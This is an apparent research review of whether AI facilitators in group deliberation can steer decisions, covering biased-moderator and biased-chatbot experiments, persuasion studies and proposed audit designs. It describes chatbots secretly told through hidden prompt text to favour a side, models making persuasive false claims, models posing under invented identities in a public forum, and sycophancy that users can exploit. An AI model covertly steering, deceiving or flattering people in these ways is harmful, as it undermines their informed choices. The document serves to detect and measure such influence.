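A vetted list of arguments helps only if the organisers want to be fair. An organiser who wants a particular result could add a sentence to the facilitator's prompt telling it which option to favour, and the members would never see it. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a language model facilitating a human group. Córdova and colleagues studied devil's-advocate messages, which come fairly close, but these opposed whichever candidate the group liked, so they did not favour one candidate throughout.

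The closest evidence comes from human moderators whom researchers told to take a side, and from language models that argued for one side in conversations with a single person.

### Human moderators with an assigned opinion

In a 2007 study, 107 students in a political science class held a binding vote on their own coursework, without knowing they were in a study. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, divided them into groups of about five and randomly assigned each group a moderator who either stayed neutral or argued for one of two options. The researchers balanced the moderators arguing for each option to avoid changing the overall result.

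In the groups with a neutral moderator, 83% voted for three short papers and 17% for one short paper and a longer final one. Support for the final paper was 20.5 percentage points higher where the moderator argued for it. Support for the short papers was 14 points higher, at about 97%, where the moderator argued for them. In a separate vote, 94% of students with a neutral moderator rejected a cumulative final exam, compared with about three-quarters of those whose moderator argued for it. The unpopular option fell well short of a majority in both votes, but shifts of this size would have decided a closer vote.

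The moderators stated their opinions openly, so the students could object, but the students didn't know that a researcher had chosen those opinions. Each moderator both endorsed an option and argued for it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment was also small, with only about 21 groups for three kinds of moderator.

Outside experiments, moderators can be much less restrained. Either Spada or Vreeland attended weekly participatory budgeting meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout, threaten participants and arrange the agenda to suit their side.

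Two national deliberations differed in how much facilitators appeared to influence the results. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, 2006) studied discussions of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where chance determined who led each group. According to Spada and Vreeland, differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in results. In Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues found no evidence of facilitator effects when a representative sample of voters discussed the country's gas revenues. The leaders in São Tomé were public officials and civil society leaders, who may well have had strong views. The Tanzanian event resembled a deliberative poll, which normally uses neutral moderators.

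### A mayor's budget and a biased chatbot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, used a task much like the charity one, but with one person at a time. They asked 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, to act as a mayor dividing leftover funds among four areas. Each participant entered a division, sent it to a chatbot for comment, discussed it and then entered a final version. Hidden text in the prompt made the chatbot lean liberal or conservative, or left it neutral. Participants knew only that they would be talking to AI models.

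The table shows how the average division changed when the chatbot leaned against the participant's own party:

| Change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats with a conservative chatbot | Republicans with a liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6* |
| Education | −5.7* | +5.0* |
| Veterans' services | +5.5* | −1.8 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

These are changes from people's own first answers, so they include any change a neutral chatbot would also have caused. The asterisks mark the four changes that differ significantly from those with the neutral chatbot. Those four changes are about as large as the drop for Global Fund for Women in the charity study, where nobody had told the facilitator to favour anything.

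Afterwards, 54% of the people with a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias protected participants from its influence, though the study may have had too few people to detect a modest benefit. The comparison between those who noticed the bias and those who didn't is also hard to interpret, because people the chatbot had persuaded may have been less inclined to call it biased. The researchers did not measure whether the shifts lasted.

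The chatbot was GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The experiment shows that even a weak model with a line of hidden text could change a budget, but the size of the change is weak evidence about current models.

### Candidates in real elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with voters during real election campaigns. According to the journal's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024. Each then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the two candidates, respectfully and with facts. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

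*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot favouring Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, in conversations of about six minutes. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to *Studies* (The Star, 2025), a news agency report that names GPT-4o and DeepSeek among the models.

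News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that after chatting with a model told to favour one side, about one in 25 participants in the United States and about one in ten in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention. It adds that a third of the American effect remained after a month. The elections were real, but the studies recorded only what people said after a chat and did not check how they voted.

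The chatbot shifted participants' views even though they knew in advance that it would try to persuade them. It is therefore doubtful that a notice such as "this facilitator favours River Street" would be enough to protect a group. In all three countries, the models also made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates, although they were instructed to use facts. If an organiser gives two facilitators matching instructions to argue for opposite sides, one side's case may still be more accurate than the other's.

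### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models with human persuaders, with nearly 7,000 people taking part between October 2025 and May 2026. The study used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The four companies that make them have all since released newer models.

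In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The models moved people further than every kind of human persuader:

| Human persuaders | How much further the models moved people (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
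| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Coaching against the models that had beaten them narrowed the gap only slightly.

The models normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words per message and made them take a minute and a half over each, they did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and across all conditions this number predicted persuasion very well. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

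In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Those who talked with the model gave about 15 pence more on average.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring for an election in which people vote months after a conversation, but less so for a group that votes when the chat ends, because the money is paid out before opinions have time to shift back.

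The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model, so these experiments can't show whether a label would have made people more careful.

### From one listener to a group

A facilitator usually says less than these persuaders did. The unrestricted models wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 messages of 294 words), while GPT-4o, as facilitator in the city study, wrote about 550 words in ten minutes for a group of five. But the slowed-down models wrote only about 350 words and still matched the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points compared with the control group. A facilitator therefore writes enough to be persuasive. However, the persuaders used nearly all their words to make a case, and a facilitator that did the same would no longer look like a facilitator.

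A facilitator might favour one side simply through what it emphasises. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the persuasion techniques of the liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots, but the chatbots talked about different aspects of the budget. The conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one a fairer society. A facilitator could do the same in a summary by giving one member's point about safety a full sentence and another's point about fairness half of one. That would probably persuade less than making 37 claims, but it would also be harder to object to.

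Members of a group can warn each other if they notice that a facilitator is biased, a protection that a person alone with a chatbot lacks. If each of three people independently had a 54% chance of noticing the bias, the chance that at least one of them noticed would be 90%. The real figure is probably lower, because Fisher and colleagues asked people directly whether the chatbot was biased, and most members of an ordinary meeting would never think about it. With private facilitators, members would also have to compare their messages first.

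On the other hand, a shared facilitator can reach everyone with one message, and in a close vote, a small shift in each member's chance of voting for an option can produce a larger shift in that option's chance of winning a majority. Suppose each member of a group has a 50% chance of voting for River Street, and the facilitator raises it to 54%. If they vote independently, the chance of a majority for River Street rises from 50% to 56% in a group of three and to 57% in a group of five. This amplification largely disappears in a lopsided group. If the facilitator raises each member's chance from 10% to 14% in a group of three, the chance of a majority rises only from 3% to 5%.

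Real group members talk to each other, so they don't vote independently. Ben may repeat the facilitator's point in his own words, so that Carla hears it again from someone with no connection to the facilitator, or he may argue against it. There is little evidence on which happens more often in groups. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups (2026)*, models took part in groups without acting as facilitators. A small proportion of models helped people converge without redirecting what they agreed on. Where models had more weight, groups converged on more abstract expressions, and people resisted the models' wording less. A facilitator is only one of several voices, but the summarising facilitator in the charity study wrote 59% of the words, and nobody knows whether the share of voices or the share of words matters.

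A facilitator could also have more influence because people presume it is neutral, and an existing experimental design could be adapted to test this. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions (2025)* describes two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups discussed the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot added missing arguments after two, five and eight minutes. It was labelled "Alex" in some of these groups and "Alex (Moderator)" in others, and the second experiment added labels that identified it as AI. The bot did not favour a side. If researchers told it to favour one and kept the labels, they could test whether the same arguments persuade people more when they come from a moderator.

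In one-to-one conversations, more claims went with more persuasion, but this may not apply to groups. In the city study, Alsobay and colleagues found that GPT-4o led group members to share more facts without changing which city the groups chose. However, those facts supported all three cities, and a facilitator told to favour one city could ask mainly for facts about it.

A facilitator told to favour one side would probably move some groups, since human moderators did so even while arguing openly. We can't estimate the size of the effect from the one-to-one results. Points in those results are shares of a budget or positions on a scale, while points in the coursework study are shares of voters, so the larger numbers in the coursework study aren't evidence that groups are easier to influence.

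### Where a facilitator's direction comes from

The evidence of influence is strongest for instructions to favour one side, though all of it comes from one-to-one chats and human moderators. *How Far Did They Go? (2026)* analyses messages from a field experiment in which models secretly joined a public online discussion under invented identities. At least some were instructed to disregard the ethical implications. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. An auditor who can get the full prompt can easily find an instruction, but it is very hard to prove from the messages alone.

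A model can also favour an option because of its training, even when nothing in its prompt tells it to. *Social Policy of Large Language Models (2026)*, which compares how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok would divide social budgets in Spain and Germany, cites earlier studies showing that models have implicit political preferences and that contact with them changes how people distribute money. Fisher and colleagues found something similar by accident. Their neutral chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support. They suspect that people's views on such obscure topics aren't firmly held, and the study had no comparison group that read about the topics elsewhere, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

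There is much less evidence that leanings a facilitator model acquired in training influence the group. The unintended shift in the charity study may be an example, but anchoring or chance could also explain it. To test this, researchers could run the same task with several models, or swap the charities' names while keeping their descriptions and see whether the shift follows the name.

Finally, a member who has learned how the facilitator behaves could steer it towards one side. If it tends to repeat neat proposals, Ana can post hers early and in round numbers. If it answers whenever someone tags it, as GPT-4o did in the city study, she can ask for a summary just after making her best point. Models' tendency to agree with the person they are talking to, known as *sycophancy*, might also help her. *The AI's Poker Face (2026)* found sycophancy in nearly all of its voice conversations with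 single users, where it affected how people experienced the conversation but not how far their opinions moved. In a group, though, Ana wants the facilitator to agree with her mainly because Ben and Carla will read what it writes.

None of the group experiments described here tested whether members can do this. The transcripts would offer some clues, such as the facilitator restating one member's proposals far more often than the others' after that member kept asking it to. Ana would leave no trace in the facilitator's instructions, and she may not realise she is doing it.

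## Which measurements reveal a facilitator's influence

If Ana gets a facilitator to keep restating her proposals, the transcript may show it, but the facilitator's instructions won't. An agreement score won't show it either. Every experiment so far has relied mainly on measurements that miss some kinds of influence:

| Study | What the facilitator could see | Who saw its messages | Main measurement | What that measurement could not detect |
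|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, Parisi and colleagues | The chat, and possibly the private divisions | Whole group | Agreement before and after the chat | Which charity gained or lost |
| City, Alsobay and colleagues | The chat, names and time left | Whole group | Facts mentioned, and the group's choice as members reported it | Members who privately preferred another city |
| Hiring, Córdova and colleagues | The chat, and who held which kind of information | Whole group, or one member each | Groups in which all three chose the right candidate | Whether the facilitator improved the choice or only won over a dissenter |
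| Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues | Every opinion and critique | Whole group | Preferences between statements, and positions before and after | Whether an ordinary conversation would have had the same effect |
| Dutch climate policy, Xia and colleagues | The chat and a collection of documents | Whole group | Whether members moved further in their group's initial direction | Whether either facilitator differed from having none |
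| Mayor's budget, Fisher and colleagues | One person's first division and messages | That person | Change in the division | How other people in a group would affect the result |

The table omits the leader election because it had no facilitator.

### Private answers before and after the discussion

If Ana gives the food bank $70 before the chat and $55 afterwards, the two private answers show that she moved by $15, whatever she wrote in the chat, but not who moved her. In the donation study, people moved almost as far without a facilitator as with one. Parisi and colleagues' index of individual movement averaged 14.7 in rounds without a facilitator, 15.4 with the principles-based one and 15.9 with the summarising one. But the index ignores direction, so people may have moved towards different charities with a facilitator than without one.

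First answers also make comparisons between conditions more precise, if they predict the final answers well. Suppose that groups' averages vary equally before and after the chat, and that the two averages correlate at 0.7. Subtracting each group's first average from its final one then removes 40% of the variance, so the study needs 40% fewer groups for the same precision. If the correlation is 0.3, subtracting increases the variance by 40%. A regression that predicts the final average from the first one avoids this risk, because it weights the first average by how well it predicts the final one.

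Asking participants beforehand may affect the result. Someone who has just entered $70 may feel committed to it, so these groups could be harder to influence than groups in ordinary meetings. Researchers can check for this by skipping the first question in some groups.

A facilitator can also make Ana much less sure of her $70 without changing the amount. Li and colleagues asked people at several stages how certain they were of their position, which would reveal such a change. The donation survey asked people whether they felt strongly about their division after each chat, but not before the first one.

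### Choices compared with a control condition

Comparing the average choice in groups with and without a facilitator is the most direct way to detect steering. This comparison revealed the smaller share for Global Fund for Women.

An average can hide influence in opposite directions, though. Suppose groups give the food bank $50 on average without a facilitator, and a facilitator pulls each group towards the first number anyone posts. If half of the groups end up $10 higher and the other half $10 lower, the average is still $50, but a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) that was $10 before is now about $14. Researchers should therefore compare the spread as well as the average.

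The choice of control groups also matters. In Li and colleagues' study, one control group watched an unrelated video and another reflected on the topic without a model. If the reflection group's discussions improved as much as those of people who had talked with the model, the benefit would come from reflecting and not from the model.

### How strong is the evidence that one charity lost money?

Parisi and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the drop in Global Fund for Women's share with each facilitator. The strength of this evidence depends on how many comparisons they made and what they counted as one observation. The calculations below are not from their paper.

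In Study 2, each charity came up in about 75 groups per condition (225 × 3/9). Comparing each of the two facilitator strategies with the unfacilitated rounds on each of the nine charities takes 18 tests. If the facilitators had no effect, 18 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0028, so a result with p < 0.001 is still significant.

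The other problem is harder to resolve. Seventy-five groups contain 225 people, and people who have just agreed on a split enter nearly the same figures. The test used was Welch's t-test, which assumes that the observations are independent. The paper doesn't make clear whether an observation was a person or a group. If it was a person, the test overstated the evidence:

1. A result that just reaches p = 0.001 has a t of about 3.3, meaning that the difference is 3.3 times its standard error.
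2. Suppose the answers of people in the same group correlate at 0.8. With three people per group, the variance of the average is then 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.8 = 2.6 times as large as the test assumed.
3. The standard error is √2.6, or about 1.6, times as large.
4. The t falls to about 2.05, which corresponds to a p of about 0.04.

That would pass a single test at 5% but falls far short of the corrected threshold. The 0.8 is an assumption, but a t of 3.3 would miss the threshold with any correlation above about 0.1.

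The larger drop, with the principles-based facilitator, is more likely to pass the threshold after correcting for groups. If the 3.8-point drop had a t of at least 3.3 and both drops had similar standard errors, the 5.5-point drop had a t of at least 4.8. Correcting for groups lowers that minimum to about 3.0, just short of the threshold, but the actual t may be higher, so the result could still pass.

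If the tests used group averages, none of this applies and both drops remain statistically significant. But with 75 groups per condition, a drop of 3.8 points would reach p < 0.001 only if the group averages had a standard deviation below about 7 points. The charity received about a third of the budget on average, so roughly two-thirds of the groups would have to give it between 26% and 40%. In one published chat the group settled on 20%, and in another the members had privately chosen 40%, 45% and 60%. These examples hint at a wider spread, and so at tests that treated each participant as a separate observation, but the researchers picked those chats because they were distinctive.

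A reader could settle the matter in minutes with the data, but the paper doesn't link to any data or code. Alsobay and colleagues did release their data, along with GRAIL, the software they built for the city study.

Both drops in Global Fund for Women's share are measured against the same 75 unfacilitated rounds, so they don't independently confirm each other. If the people in those rounds happened to be unusually generous to the charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share even if neither did.

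A permutation test would handle these problems together. Because chance decided which of a group's three rounds had which facilitator, the researchers can imitate that lottery on a computer:

1. Shuffle the three condition labels within every group.
2. Recalculate all 18 differences, each divided by its standard error, and write down the largest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how often the largest shuffled value is at least as large as the one for Global Fund for Women.

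If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the drop is probably not due to chance. The shuffling keeps each group's members together, and taking the largest of the 18 values corrects for the number of tests.

The main result of the hiring study has neither problem. Córdova and colleagues counted each group once, and their p-value of 0.022 for each kind of facilitator is below 0.025, the corrected threshold for two tests.

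### Agreement and shares of speech

An agreement score shows whether members ended up closer together, but not which option they moved towards. Researchers can easily fix this by publishing the average choice next to the score. In a vote, they can publish how many members chose each option, so that readers can tell whether groups chose better or were just unanimous more often.

Each member's share of the conversation shows whether the facilitator crowds people out or gets quiet members to write more, but a facilitator can also strongly affect the decision without changing these shares. In the hiring study, far more of the facilitated groups voted unanimously, even though groups in all conditions sent about as many messages and their members' contributions were about equally uneven.

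Counting particular words adds little. Parisi and colleagues counted words such as "because", "think" and "so" as signs of reasoning, but "I think so too" contains two of these words and gives no reason. Members used 2.80 of them per round without a facilitator and 2.68 with the principles-based facilitator, which was supposed to ask people for reasons.

Reading the messages works better. Córdova and colleagues classified all 3,655 human messages in the hiring study by hand, and two people independently classified 22% of the transcripts. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.71 and 0.79 for most types of message but 0.66 for messages agreeing with a choice, the type that the facilitators increased the most. Random mistakes would mostly make a difference between conditions harder to detect. But coders who can tell which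 groups had a facilitator could create a false difference, so they should work from transcripts that don't show this.

### Whether members take up what the facilitator wrote

*Uptake* means that members adopt wording or proposals that the facilitator introduced or repeated. Measuring it can help explain how a facilitator influenced a decision.

The donation chat that GPT-5 mini opened with three ready-made splits shows how extensive uptake can be. One member, Llama, replied only "option b". The facilitator recorded that option, 20/30/50, as Llama's own proposal, averaged it with another member's split, and asked everyone to accept the result, to which Llama replied "accept". Two of Llama's first three contributions therefore consisted of agreeing to numbers the model had written.

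Later in the same chat, Swan wrote "go 40-40-20" and then added "20 for rainforest". The facilitator still counted 40 for the rainforest charity when it averaged three inputs for the final split. Another of the inputs was the facilitator's own earlier average, which Llama had accepted. The facilitator posted 21/34/45, with the rainforest charity listed first, and the chat closed four seconds later, so nobody had time to object. With Swan's clarification, the result would have been about 14/34/52.

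However, counting matches between the facilitator's messages and the final answers would exaggerate its influence. In another published chat, the group adopted Gorilla's proposal of 40/30/30 after Claude 4.5 Haiku restated it. But Tiger had already sided with Gorilla, and Elephant had asked about lowering a 70% share to 40%, so the facilitator was describing an agreement that had mostly formed. Participants also restate each other's proposals in groups without a facilitator. In one such group, Lion proposed a split, Cat repeated it in full and everyone agreed.

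Researchers therefore need to know how much uptake would occur anyway. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, estimated this for words. Participants answered customers' complaints with help from ChatGPT, then discussed the work face to face with another person. The researchers randomly instructed the model to write either empathically or formally. Handling complaints gives everyone some of the same vocabulary, so the researchers counted only the reuse of AI-specific words beyond what the shared task would produce. They report that the AI's wording carried over into the later conversation.

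In a second experiment, where teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant, Riedl and colleagues also tracked which topics a team discussed and when. Tracking topics could reveal a facilitator that directs attention without supplying memorable phrases. But someone can borrow a facilitator's word or follow its topic and still vote as planned, so for a group decision it matters more whether people adopt its proposals.

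The cleanest way to measure the effect of restating a member's split is to withhold some restatements at random. Whenever the model writes one, the software posts or discards it with equal probability. The researcher then compares how close the final answers are to the split in the message in the two cases. Popular proposals are as likely to be posted as discarded, so their popularity can't explain a difference. This would also test Parisi and colleagues' suggestion that restating unusual splits changes how the money is allocated.

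The software in the hiring study already discards a message if someone posts before the message is ready, so adding a coin flip should be easy. The analysis needs more care because a restatement in the second minute can change everything that follows, including what the model restates next. The simplest comparison therefore uses only the first coin flip in each group.

### Self-reports

Participants are a poor source for how much a facilitator influenced them, though only they can report whether they felt heard or pressured. In *DeliberationBench*, where people discussed policy with one of six models, participants rated the models quite differently on accuracy, how compelling they were and how enjoyable they were. GPT-5 scored below the others on most of these ratings, yet the models' effects on opinions didn't differ significantly. Riedl and colleagues also report that AI influenced people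 even when they had little trust in it.

A specific question is more useful than a general rating. The donation survey asked people who had changed how they divided the money what had influenced them. The paper doesn't report their answers, but comparing them with the transcripts could show whether people noticed the facilitator's influence. Someone who credits Ben with a split that the facilitator had restated three times might not have noticed the facilitator's part in the decision.

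### Logs of prompts and access

The full prompts record a facilitator's instructions and access, but not whether its messages changed anyone's mind.

An auditor can also use the logs to test a facilitator without participants, by taking the prompts from finished sessions, swapping the names of two charities throughout, and running the model again. If the model restates low figures for Global Fund for Women more often than the same figures for WildAid, it treats the two names differently. The auditor has to run each prompt many times, because the facilitators in the donation study used a setting that lets the same prompt produce different messages.

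The auditor also needs the same version of the model. Parisi and colleagues give the date of each version they used, which would help as long as the companies keep those versions available. A difference in the messages wouldn't prove that the groups' decisions changed, but it would be worth testing with people.

### Randomly choosing which option the facilitator favours

In a stronger design, the researcher randomly assigns the direction of the influence, instructing the facilitator to favour the food bank in half of the groups and the shelter in the other half. The model, its name and the schedule are the same in every group, so if the first half gives more to the food bank, the instruction caused the difference.

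Comparing groups whose facilitators are instructed to push in opposite directions also takes fewer groups than comparing them with groups that have no facilitator. Suppose the instruction moves a group's average by $4 in either direction, and the averages have a standard deviation of $15. Detecting the $4 difference from groups without a facilitator takes about 220 groups per condition. Detecting the $8 difference between the two instructed halves takes only about 55 per condition. Groups without a facilitator are still useful because a model may argue better for one side than for the other.

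A researcher could also forbid content interventions, so that the facilitator can favour the food bank only through its summaries, questions and the order in which it invites people to speak. A difference between the two halves would show that process interventions alone can steer a decision. This would directly test the professional ideal that a facilitator who stays out of the content is neutral.

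Spada and Vreeland randomly varied which option human moderators favoured, and Fisher and colleagues did the same with chatbots that talked to one person at a time. No published study appears to have done this with a language model facilitating a human group.

The design measures how far a facilitator can steer participants when instructed to. It can't show whether an ordinary facilitator favours an option without being told to, so it complements a comparison with unfacilitated groups but can't replace it.

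It also requires hiding the facilitator's preference from participants, since Ana would read its messages differently if she knew it favoured the food bank. Ethics boards generally accept this only if the study can't work otherwise and participants learn the truth afterwards. The consent form can still disclose the possibility: "An AI facilitator will join your chat. Its instructions may favour one of the options. We will tell you which one when the study ends." This warning might make people more careful and shrink the effect. But all groups would get the same warning, so the comparison would remain fair, and any effect that remained would be more worrying. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, the bot still broadened discussions when participants knew it was an AI, so disclosure does not always cancel a bot's effect.

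The debriefing should come immediately after the final answers. It should name the favoured option, show the instruction and explain why the researchers withheld it. Knowing about the instruction may not undo its effect, so the debriefing should also present the best case for the other option. If real money is at stake, participants should then be able to change how they divided it, and the payout should follow the revised division. The researchers can still use the original division in their analysis.

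Participants should be able to withdraw their data, but each person's messages are part of the group's conversation, so removing one person may make the whole group's data unusable. People who feel that a facilitator manipulated them may also be more likely to withdraw, which could make the facilitator look less influential than it was. Researchers should at least report withdrawals separately for each instruction given to the facilitator.

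### Randomly choosing whether the facilitator sees earlier answers

The lottery can also decide what is in the prompt. Every group answers the first survey, and the software then chooses at random whether to include the group's answers in the facilitator's prompt. All participants have to be told that the facilitator may see their answers. Otherwise, the two sets of groups might answer the survey differently.

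The final choices would show whether a facilitator's access to earlier answers changes decisions. The transcripts would show more specific effects, such as whether the facilitator asks people with a certain view to speak first or mentions a figure that nobody has posted. Córdova and colleagues gave their private and shared facilitators different lists of who held what, but the facilitators also differed in who saw their messages, so the study can't isolate the effect of access. No published group experiment appears to have randomized access to earlier answers.

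Combining the two lotteries would show whether access makes a biased facilitator more effective. The amounts in this example are invented:

| Average for the food bank | Told to favour the food bank | Told to favour the shelter | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the chat | $53 | $47 | $6 |
| Also sees the first answers | $57 | $43 | $14 |

Access adds $8 to the effect of the instruction. If both instructions specify the same amount of persuasion, access alone may leave the average at $50, so a study that varied only access could fail to detect the $8 difference.

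The combined design needs many groups because the $8 is a difference between two differences. With the same total number of groups, its standard error is twice that of the instruction's overall effect, so detecting it takes four times as many groups as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The design needs no further deception, however, because the notice about access is true for everyone.

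### Comparing a model's influence with that of human deliberation

None of these measurements shows whether the influence was good or bad. *DeliberationBench*, a test by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, uses deliberative polls as the standard for judging this. If people who talk with a model change their opinions in the same direction as participants in such a poll, that counts in the model's favour. People who disagree about a policy can still accept this standard if they agree that deliberative polls are a legitimate way to change minds.

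The experiment had 4,088 American participants, 65 policy proposals and six models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each person rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with a model and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of participants discussed the topic, and the rest talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change for each proposal with the change in one of four deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023.

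The changes tended to go in the same direction, both for proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and for proposals on how AI chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this, so chatting with a model doesn't by itself explain the pattern. About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views.

Disagreement followed a different pattern. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls on American policy, but did not narrow after the conversations with models. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after those conversations, though not significantly more than among people who had talked about travel. The researchers suspect the models' sycophancy is the reason but haven't tested this.

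A deliberative poll is open to dispute as a benchmark. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and anyone who thinks those were slanted has little reason to trust the poll. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the idea of deliberation behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration and other issues because too much had changed since the last poll.

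In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt raise two further problems. They have to assume that a different random sample of the public would have shifted in much the same way. And a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments, so they want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness. They don't want developers to train models to match the polls. A model might also inform people better than the poll did, and it would be wrong to penalise it for that.

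A correlation across proposals also does not detect some kinds of steering. Suppose deliberation changed support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1, and a model changed it by +2.5, +1.5 and +0.5. The changes are perfectly correlated, but the model increased support for the third proposal, while deliberation reduced it. An auditor would have to check each proposal separately, as the researchers recommend for large differences.

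A deliberative poll is a partly circular standard for judging facilitators, because moderators usually lead its small groups. The experiment also involved only one-to-one conversations. Most groups would have no poll result to compare theirs with, because nobody has held a deliberative poll on questions such as how to divide $100 between a food bank and an animal shelter.

### A minimum set for a new study

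A study that wants to detect a facilitator's influence on a decision needs at least these measurements:

1. Every member's private answer before and after the discussion. The software should assign groups to conditions only after the first answers are in. If members can't have a view beforehand, as in a leader election among strangers, their full rankings afterwards are the best substitute.
2. The same answers from control groups that do the task without the facilitator.
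3. The average result for each option in each condition and how widely groups differ, along with any agreement score. The researchers should decide in advance which differences to test, treat the group as the unit and correct for the number of tests. A study of steering also needs enough groups to detect a shift towards one option, which can take far more than detecting a change in agreement.
4. A record of each proposal that shows who posted it first, whether the facilitator introduced or repeated it, and who adopted it afterwards. Control groups provide the baseline.
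5. Every call to the model, with the full prompt, the model version and the response, including the calls after which it stayed silent.
6. One question after the final answer: "Did the facilitator seem to favour an option, and if so, which?" The answers show whether people noticed any steering.

Apart from the control groups, these measurements mostly require a few survey questions, some storage and time to read transcripts. A researcher who can recruit more participants should randomly vary the messages the facilitator posts, the answers it receives or the option it favours, depending on the kind of influence being studied.
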